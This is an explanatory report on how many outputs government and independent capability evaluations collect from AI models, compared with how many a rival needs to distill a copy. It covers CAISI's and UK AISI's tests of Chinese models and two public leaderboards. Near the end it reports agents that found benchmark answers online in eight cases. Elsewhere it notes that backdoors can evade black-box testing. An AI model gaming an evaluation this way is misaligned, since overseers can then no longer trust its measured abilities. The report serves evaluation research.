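# How many model outputs a capability evaluation needs, and how many it takes to copy the model

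## What an evaluator and a copier each take from a model

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator sends the model prompts, such as exam questions or broken software to repair, then collects the outputs and grades them. Governments run these tests to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, and some of the models that worry them come from companies in other countries. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects the outputs and trains a second model (the student) to reproduce them.

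Evaluators and copiers both send prompts to a model and keep the outputs, so permission to test a model may also be permission to copy it. An evaluator needs a score, and could in principle delete each output after grading it. A copier needs the text itself and has little use for a score except to sort good outputs from bad ones, which makes an evaluator's graded archive better raw material than an ungraded one. Whether this should worry the company that owns the model depends mostly on how many outputs it takes to reach a verdict that people will accept, and how many it takes to train a useful copy.

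### Black-box access

Someone with black-box access to a model can send prompts and read outputs, but cannot see the model's internal computation or its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one), or permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes all of the internals and the weights.

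Their black-box tier is broader than its name suggests. It can include a version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and safety filters that the evaluator may switch off. It can also include the raw reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which many companies hide from customers or show only in summary. An evaluator wants the trace because it helps distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to, while a copier wants it because the steps are much of what a student model learns from. Two evaluators with black-box access can therefore get very different material.

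Outside evaluators usually get this tier of access or less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, think auditors should get at least black-box access. They see real merits in it because it keeps the company's algorithms and data private, allows one standard test to work on models with very different internals, and leaves no dispute that the recorded behaviour came from the system under test. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's best performance.

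A foreign evaluator has particular reason not to expect deeper access to a model. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and white-box access might let an evaluator recover some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work on both risks. A company may accept them with a domestic tester under contract but not with another country's government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that closer joint testing may require privileged access to the models, which a partner could then compromise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same difficulty with treaty inspectors, who must see enough to know they are testing the right model.

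Even allied governments struggle to get access to models for testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, only in September 2026. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, further complicated by White House restrictions on foreign users. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In October, the British AI minister announced that the institute had access to the latest generation of models, and added that one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

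EU law offers a way around this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand source code, weights and access to the machines that host a model. The Commission may also require the company to stop logging its activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. The company would then have no count of its own of what the evaluator took. Using these powers on an American company may be harder. Two months before the regulation, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described European regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access.

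The hard case, then, is a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights and sells only the outputs, under test by a foreign body that holds black-box access and runs the test outside any secure environment that would keep the outputs in. (If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download the model and the question lapses.)

### How distillation works

Distillation from outputs alone takes four steps, which *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form.

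1. The copier chooses a set of prompts. It need not know the answers, though knowing them helps later.
2. It sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and stores the outputs. For a reasoning model, each output holds a reasoning trace, if the company shows it, and an answer.
3. It filters the outputs. It may keep only correct answers, or only those on which several outputs agree, and some copiers rewrite the traces to make them easier to learn from.
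4. It trains the student on what remains. This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

The student is normally a working language model before any of this starts, so distillation adds to abilities it already has. Training consists of adjusting the student's weights, written θ, to make the following quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

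$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{S}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t};\theta)\right]$$

Here *q* is a prompt, *y* is the teacher's output and 𝒟 is the filtered collection of such pairs. At each position *t*, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's output up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The formula adds up the penalties along each output and averages the totals over the collection. After enough adjustment, the student assigns high probability to the teacher's next token and produces similar text when it generates on its own.

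That line doesn't refer to the teacher's internals, so black-box access is enough. In a richer method, the student learns from the teacher's full set of token probabilities at each position, not just the token it wrote. That method needs grey-box access, and Luo and colleagues add that it assumes the teacher and student share a token vocabulary.

Some outputs also teach a student model more than others. Luo and colleagues trained three students on two sets of 10,000 maths solutions, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The solutions in one set contained abandoned approaches, and those in the other did not. The students generally scored higher and wrote shorter answers when trained on the second set. The number of outputs is therefore only a rough guide to how much a student can learn from them. Evaluation outputs may be among the less useful ones, because evaluators like to pick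 tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and solutions to those tasks probably contain many dead ends.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, including abilities nobody has thought to test. The theft takes a break-in or an insider, but no prompts. A distiller ends up with another model, with its own weights, that resembles the teacher to some degree on the sort of prompts the distiller sent.

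### Tasks, attempts, requests and tokens

Evaluators and copiers measure what they take from a model in different units, which can differ in size by factors of thousands. A *task* is one distinct problem. An *attempt* is one try at a task, and evaluators often run several because a model's outputs vary. A *request* is one call to the model with one reply; companies that report copying campaigns also call this an exchange. Output *tokens* measure how much text the model wrote.

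A multiple-choice question is one task, which the model answers in one attempt with one request and perhaps 200 tokens. An agentic task, which the model works on over many steps with tools, can take many requests in a single attempt. Suppose an online shop's software charges some customers twice, and the task is to find and fix the fault. The model's first reply is a command to list the files. A program around the model runs the command and sends the result back in a second request. The model then opens a file, runs a test, edits a line, and tries something else when the test fails. After 50 requests the test passes. If the replies averaged 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and code, that single attempt produced 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 output tokens.

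An evaluator who makes five attempts at each of 100 such tasks collects 500 transcripts, each the full record of one attempt, including tool results. These take 25,000 requests and contain 50 million output tokens. An evaluator who asks 100 multiple-choice questions once each collects 20,000 tokens, though both could truthfully report a test of 100 tasks.

A total count of input and output tokens can greatly overstate what a copier could use, for two reasons. First, the program usually resends the whole record so far with every request, so the model rereads its own earlier replies. In the example, that rereading alone comes to about 2.45 million input tokens, some 25 times the output. Second, the model may write reasoning tokens that the company never shows, and nobody outside can train on those, even if the customer pays for them.

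Figures for copying a model need the same care. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 examples from a pool of 90,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, three for each of 30,000 questions, so the headline number of examples is a third of the number of outputs in the pool. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, an advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models, count requests and tokens. Neither count can be converted into a number of tasks unless we know what the requests were for.

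### What counts as a copy

"Copying the model" covers at least three outcomes, and they probably need very different amounts of material.

- **(a) Manner.** The student learns to reason or answer in the teacher's manner. A model that used to blurt out an answer now works through a problem in steps and checks the result. Its scores may well rise, but largely because it makes better use of what it already knew.
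- **(b) One domain.** The student gains markedly in one field, such as competition maths or software repair, on problems that were not in its training set.
- **(c) Broad match.** The student performs about as well as the teacher across the board, including in fields the copier never asked about.

Progress towards (b) does not necessarily lead to (c). Training a student on one kind of task can make it lose general abilities it had before. Luo and colleagues list this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the drawbacks of fine-tuning directly on a teacher's outputs. They also cite evidence that small students do not consistently benefit from the long reasoning of much larger teachers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records on distillation. It similarly reported, in an article The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown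 rivals*, that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

That offers the teacher's owner limited comfort, because a rival who wants a model that finds security flaws would be satisfied with (b).

### What counts as convincing

An evaluation has no single size either, because it depends on what the evaluator wants to establish.

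The most modest aim is to rank two models. Suppose each solves about 60% of 400 tasks, with one attempt at each. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points for each model and 3.5 for the gap between them. A four-point lead could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error of the gap to two points, so that a four-point lead begins to be evidence of a real difference, takes 1,200 tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this error, since a hard task lowers both scores. In general, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

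A government more often wants to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as completing half of a set of hacking tasks. Cen and Alur treat such an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, sets acceptable rates of false alarms and misses, and calculates how much evidence it needs. The presumption determines whether somebody must prove the model dangerous or prove it safe. The number of tasks then depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Thirty tasks are enough if the model solves 5% of them, but if it solves 48%, the auditor needs about 2,500 to put two standard errors between the score and the threshold. Sampling error may not be the main worry, because a low score can also come from weak elicitation. To rule that out, an evaluator has to try other prompts and better tools, and each trial adds more outputs to the archive.

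Ruling out a rare behaviour takes more attempts than an evaluator's other aims. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so if 3,000 attempts show no misbehaviour, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in a thousand attempts. Lowering that bound to once in 100,000 takes 300,000 attempts. Both bounds apply only to the kind of prompt the evaluator sent. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, could go undetected through any number of clean attempts, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. These attempts may also yield some of the least useful training data for a copier, since 300,000 polite refusals of much the same request would probably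 teach a student model little beyond how to refuse.

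## Government tests of a foreign model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, regularly tests Chinese models. Its reports give enough detail to estimate how many attempts each verdict is based on. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and by early July it had assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Both developers publish their models' weights.

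### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking benchmark draws on 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. The two non-public benchmarks were ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden test cases check the result.

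In mathematics the model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then one of the strongest American models. On graduate-level science questions it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gaps were much wider elsewhere: 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles, 44% against 78% on PortBench and 32% against 71% on the hacking challenges. (CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of those challenges and estimated the full score statistically.)

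CAISI then combined the results into one score per model, using a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). This gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's, so it would solve over 90% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. The smaller American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, too close to DeepSeek to rank the two with confidence.

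CAISI concluded from these numbers that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released some eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model had matched American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But it gave each of the five domains equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks, counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and well in mathematics, so a different weighting would probably have produced a shorter lag.

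The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the US and China, but noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. It suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. More attempts would not settle the dispute, because it is about which tasks to count.

### The attempts behind GLM-5.2's scores

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful for counting outputs because it gives a standard error for every benchmark score. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

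The standard error depends on the number of attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, and each attempt counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent attempts divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is its square root:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198), or 2.0 percentage points, which matches the figure CAISI reports. The score also matches 181 correct answers out of 198, so CAISI evidently asked each question once.

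Rearranging the formula to *n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*SE*² gives an estimate of the number of attempts behind any score. The estimate is imprecise on its own because the published errors have only one decimal place. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 ± 0.8 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, which implies about 190 to 245 attempts. The total should be a multiple of 30, which leaves 210 and 240. Getting 207 correct out of 210 rounds to 98.6%, but no whole number out of 240 does, so CAISI seems to have run each problem seven times. The same reasoning gives four attempts per problem on the other two mathematics sets.

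The table applies this to all nine benchmarks. Its attempt counts are inferred on the assumption that CAISI treated attempts as independent when it calculated its errors.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | GLM-5.2's score, % | Inferred attempts | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 489 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 489 | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 285 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 285 | 1 million weighted tokens |
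| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another language | Not stated | 41.7 ± 4.5 | At most 120 | 1 million weighted tokens |
| ExploitBench | Turning browser flaws into attacks | 41 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | About 123 | 300 messages |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 198 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 198 | Not stated |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Not stated | 74.5 ± 3.1 | About 200 | Not stated |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 30 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 210 | Not stated |
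| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 55 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 220 | Not stated |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 58 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 232 | Not stated |

The total is about 1,960 attempts without PortBench and at most 2,080 with it, or roughly 2,000.

Two rows are less reliable than the rest. PortBench gives partial credit for each hidden test case passed, and partial credit varies less than pass-or-fail scoring, so the formula gives only a maximum. ExploitBench also gives partial credit. Each of its 41 tasks presents a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model earns up to 16 "flags" for progressively more powerful attacks. The published standard errors for all four models fit three attempts per task if every flag counts as an independent result. But the flags aren't independent, because a model that gains full control of the program has usually collected the easier flags on the way. The true uncertainty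 is therefore probably larger than 0.9 points. CAISI's next report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, nearly three of these standard errors higher. The larger uncertainty could explain the difference, but so could a change in the test's set-up.

Repeated attempts cause a similar difficulty in mathematics. Four attempts at each of the 55 PUMaC problems give a good estimate of how the model would do on the same problems again. They give a less precise estimate of how it would do on new problems, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it every time. As an estimate of performance on new problems, the PUMaC score has a standard error somewhere between the reported 1.4 points and the 2.8 that 55 single attempts would give.

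The total of 2,000 also leaves out some of CAISI's testing. CAISI found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai, so it must have run at least some of those problems both with and without the prompt. It reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check its setup, and separately tested the model's safeguards and resistance to hijacking. The full archive of outputs was probably much larger than the published scores required.

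CAISI seems to have run fewer agentic attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 report gives standard errors for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its standard error of 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified implies about 250 attempts, half the number of tasks in that benchmark. CAISI did not report an ExploitBench score for it.

### How much text the attempts could produce

CAISI capped the agentic attempts with budgets in "weighted tokens", and used the same budgets for both models: one million for a hacking challenge or a PortBench task, and 500,000 for a software repair. It defines the unit as

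$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,T$$

where *O* is the number of output tokens, *U* the number of unique input tokens and *T* the total input, including everything the program resends. The weights resemble a price list. OpenAI charged about a sixth as much for fresh input to GPT-5.4 mini as for output, and under 2% as much for input it had stored from an earlier request.

An attempt could produce its full budget in output only if the model read nothing. Multiplying attempts by budgets therefore gives an upper limit:

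- 489 software repairs × 500,000 = 244.5 million
- 285 hacking challenges × 1 million = 285 million
- at most 120 PortBench attempts × 1 million = 120 million

That comes to about 650 million output tokens. The real figure must be far lower, because agents read a great deal. In the earlier example of a repair with 50 replies of 2,000 tokens each, if every tool result adds another 2,000, the model writes 100,000 tokens and reads about 100,000 tokens of distinct tool results, and its total input is 4.9 million tokens. The weighted total is 100,000 + 23,000 + 98,000 = 221,000, less than half of which is output. If the attempt continues, the resent record takes up a growing share of the budget. The model would reach the 500,000 limit after about 85 requests, with 170,000 output tokens written, and the one-million limit after about 130 requests, with 260,000. At those rates, even if every attempt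 ran to its limit, the three benchmarks would yield about 190 million output tokens.

In CAISI's tests, ExploitBench had a limit of 300 messages per task but no token budget. Its 123 attempts could have taken up to 36,900 requests, or about 74 million output tokens at 2,000 per reply. The remaining 1,060 attempts were at science and mathematics questions, and would add about 21 million tokens at a guess of 20,000 tokens of reasoning each. On these assumptions, the scores for GLM-5.2 took fewer than 300 million output tokens, nearly all of them from about 1,000 agentic attempts.

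### What precision costs

The three mathematics sets took about a third of all attempts but did little to separate the models. On PUMaC, for example, the five models in CAISI's comparison scored between 95.5% and 97.7%, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points. PortBench was far more informative, with at most 120 attempts. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 ± 4.0. The standard error of the gap is √(4.5² + 4.0²), or 6.0 points, so the 19-point gap is more than three standard errors wide. A small test was enough because the gap was large, and the result was credible because CAISI had kept the tasks private, so Z.ai could not have trained on them.

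Small gaps are much more expensive to detect. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models that each solve about 80% of tasks. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. The number of independent tasks it needs for each model is

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of three points, this gives 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0009, or about 2,800 tasks per model. That one comparison would take more attempts than CAISI used for all its capability scores for GLM-5.2. At the same error rates, the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified are enough to detect a gap of about seven points.

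Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because only tasks that one model solves and the other fails show which is better. If two models near 80% had independent results, they would differ on 32% of tasks, but the real figure is likely to be lower. If they differ on 15%, with one model alone solving 9% and the other alone solving 6%, the number of tasks needed falls from 2,800 to about 1,300. If they differ on 10%, with the same three-point gap, it falls to under 900. CAISI already ran its models on the same tasks, so anyone with the task-by-task results could make more precise comparisons than the published error estimates allow.

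When scores are published without error estimates, readers may mistake noise for a real difference. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published scores without error estimates or the number of attempts. It called the model a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1. On GPQA, Kimi scored 83.8% and DeepSeek 79.3%. If each model answered 198 questions once, the standard error of that 4.5-point gap was 3.9 points, so Kimi's lead could easily be chance. Evidence for even a modest improvement had to come from the other benchmarks.

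At 200 tokens an answer, 2,800 multiple-choice questions yield 560,000 output tokens, while the same number of software repairs could yield up to 1.4 billion at CAISI's budget. A government can measure small differences in ability without collecting much text if short answers demonstrate that ability, but for hacking and software repair they mostly don't.

### Shorter tests, larger gaps

An evaluation may not need to draw fine distinctions to be useful to a government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached nearly the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, using a separate set of tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 evaluations of narrow hacking skills. CAISI had also named Opus 4.6 as the closest match, after using 285 challenges and 41 exploit tasks.

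*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on even less. The two institutes published it in July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before the company's promised deadline for publishing the weights. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests, and said this was because of how the model was hosted. The main evidence came from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and ten attempts at The Last Ones, a "cyber range", or simulated network that the model attacks from end to end. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

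On ExploitBench, the strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Forty-one tasks are enough to establish a gap that large. But zero successes in 41 tries shows only, with 95% confidence, that Kimi K3's underlying success rate is below about 7%, which might not reassure a government. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's estimated overall hacking ability is also wider than those for other models because the estimate is based on this benchmark alone.

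The range gave a less certain result. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference as large as one against seven would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the models were equally capable, and one against six just under 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. It was 17 for Kimi K3, 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. An evaluator who only needs to know whether Kimi K3 can ever take over a small, weakly defended network without help needs no more attempts, because the single success proves that it can.

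UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of the ten attempts, so together the attempts could have used a billion, more than the upper limit for GLM-5.2's three budgeted benchmarks combined. In such long attempts, most of the tokens are probably the record of earlier steps being fed back into the model. If the attempts used the full billion and 2% of it was output, the ten transcripts would contain 20 million output tokens, all about one simulated network.

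### Published weights and closed models

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by downloading their weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and running them on its own cloud servers. The tests created no new risk of copying, because CAISI already had the weights and sent no requests to either company's service.

An evaluator that runs the weights itself also gets white-box access and can repeat a test as often as its computers allow. The developer doesn't learn which tasks were used, which helps keep a benchmark such as PortBench private. The evaluator still has to show that its copy behaves like the product people use. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers, and warned that tests through the company's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

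The weights of the American models in CAISI's comparison are secret, so CAISI tested these models differently, sending requests through cloud services to versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer could not have bought this access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI made agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, with some tests in classified settings. Edwards also reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards.

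CAISI's runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview are the closest guide to what a foreign government would collect from a closed American model. The published errors imply about 1,765 attempts, plus an unknown number on PortBench. The total is lower than GLM-5.2's because one mathematics set apparently received about 40 attempts instead of 232. CAISI is an American agency working with American companies, but an institute in Beijing that ran the same tests would hold a similar archive, including hundreds of transcripts of a leading model breaking into software with its safeguards down. Anthropic would have to agree to those tests, whereas Z.ai had no say in CAISI's tests of its model.

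The archive would also grow with each new release. CAISI published tests of three Chinese models between May and July 2026. When Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* compared the two countries later that year, the leading models were by then Kimi K3.1 Pro in China and Claude Fable 5.2 in the United States. An evaluator that repeated a 2,000-attempt test on five successive versions of a closed model would hold 10,000 transcripts, though the older ones would show weaker abilities.

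The asymmetry depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October 2026 proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce that would require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert consider the alarm about it overblown, though they report that many specialists see a framework Beijing could later use to regulate its AI industry. If Beijing started withholding weights, CAISI would need a Chinese company's permission to run tests that now require none.

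## Public benchmark suites and agent leaderboards

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, foreign evaluators could still pay for access to their models, unless the companies refused to sell it to them. Independent testers already test closed American models this way. Two of them, a company and an academic group, publish enough detail to show how many outputs a broad test takes.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

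Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs each model through nine evaluations and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. The table lists the evaluations in version 5.0.1, current in November 2026.

| Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Share of score | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces business documents from large sets of files | 91 | 1 | 91 | 15% | 500 |
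| AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows in simulated office software | 657 | 1 | 657 | 5% | 50 |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5% | One reply |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 396 | 15% | 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software, data and security work at a command line | 66 | 3 | 198 | 10% | 500 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Does scientific research work at a command line | 70 | 3 | 210 | 15% | 1,000 |
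| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | Solves physics problems | 40 | 5 | 200 | 10% | Not stated |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 15% | One reply |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | One reply |
| **Total** | | **5,156** | | **6,252** | **100%** | |

Of the 6,252 attempts, 4,000 are single questions that the model answers once. Another 1,552 are agentic tasks, and the remaining 700 are physics problems and questions on long documents. The true total is 150 higher, because Artificial Analysis runs all 70 CritPt problems five times but doesn't score the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt.

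Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, generated 128 million output tokens on the index at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. The median for comparable models was 65.4 million. These figures are for version 5.0 or 5.0.1 of the index, which use the same nine evaluations and differ only in how Artificial Analysis grades CritPt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million tokens and scored 57 to Opus 5's 44, also according to Artificial Analysis, so a higher score doesn't necessarily require more text. An older Artificial Analysis page gives 60 million for Astra, apparently on version 4.3, so token totals need to be reported with the index version.

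Opus 5's published total works out to about 20,500 output tokens per attempt, or 24,800 per task if it leaves out repeats. Token use varies widely around this average. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model took 36 minutes on a typical AA-Briefcase task. At the 77 tokens per second listed for Opus 5, that is up to 167,000 output tokens for one attempt.

These totals suggest that the earlier ceiling of 300 million output tokens for CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 was generous. Artificial Analysis ran about 50% more agentic attempts than CAISI, plus thousands of questions, and even a wordy model wrote less than half that ceiling, though some of the agentic tasks are short. The index would take about 585,000 requests if every agentic attempt ran to its step limit, but the real number must be much lower, because Opus 5 would have averaged barely 200 tokens per reply over that many requests.

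At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens, the 128 million tokens cost $3,200. The input that agents read and reread adds to the cost, but a government or a rival company could easily afford the test. Some of the output might be hidden reasoning, though.

### How precise the index is

Sampling error in the overall score is small. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose score comes partly from comparing models' work in pairs. If a model succeeds half the time in each of the other eight evaluations, which gives the largest standard error, and repeating a task adds no information, their weighted errors combine to about 1.5 points. If every repeat counts as an independent attempt, the combined error is about 0.9 points. The 13-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 is therefore far too large to be luck. A one-point lead, such as the one Claude Opus 4.8 held over GPT-5.5 when Artificial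 Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 in June, means little.

Almost all of this error comes from the 308 tasks in FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench sets, which together make up half the score. The 4,000 single questions make up a quarter of the score but contribute at most about 5% of the variance. Adding another 10,000 questions of the same kind would hardly make the index more precise. More agentic tasks would help, but they produce long transcripts.

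The tasks also go out of date. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond from the index in September 2026 and has stopped reporting AIME 2025, a set of competition problems similar to those on which GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%. It had removed another test in June because leading models all did too well on it. To keep telling strong models apart, an evaluator must therefore collect outputs on new tasks, even from models it has tested before.

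### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agentic benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The models made 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000, and the model calls contained 2.5 billion tokens. The average was about 2,400 attempts and 280 million tokens per model, or 115,000 tokens per attempt.

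The nine benchmarks contain only about 1,100 tasks in total, but there were 2,400 attempts per model. Part of the difference comes from scaffolds, the prompts, tools and control programs that turn a language model into an agent. Kapoor and colleagues ran four of the benchmarks with two scaffolds each, although they later discarded one of these because of a fault. They also tested several models at two levels of reasoning effort. The attempts for each model therefore cover several agents built on it.

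Most of the 2.5 billion tokens were probably earlier context sent again with each request, not new output. If every reply and tool result is 1,000 tokens long, then after 11 requests the model has written 11,000 tokens, but the calls contain 121,000 in total, close to the leaderboard's average. At that ratio, the whole project would have produced about 230 million output tokens, or 25 million per model. This estimate depends on a guess about the length of replies, and longer replies would raise it.

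The choice of scaffold affected both cost and ranking. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better there with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, doing so in 11 of 12 comparisons on a software-repair benchmark and 9 of 12 on one about reproducing research. Raising a model's reasoning effort improved results less reliably, and in 21 of 36 comparisons it left accuracy the same or made it worse.

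Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the transcripts for behaviour that the scores would not show. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed attempts had run into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, that may have been unrelated to the model's ability. The search also revealed the fault in the discarded scaffold, whose instructions had included real test examples, but only after the team had paid for the runs.

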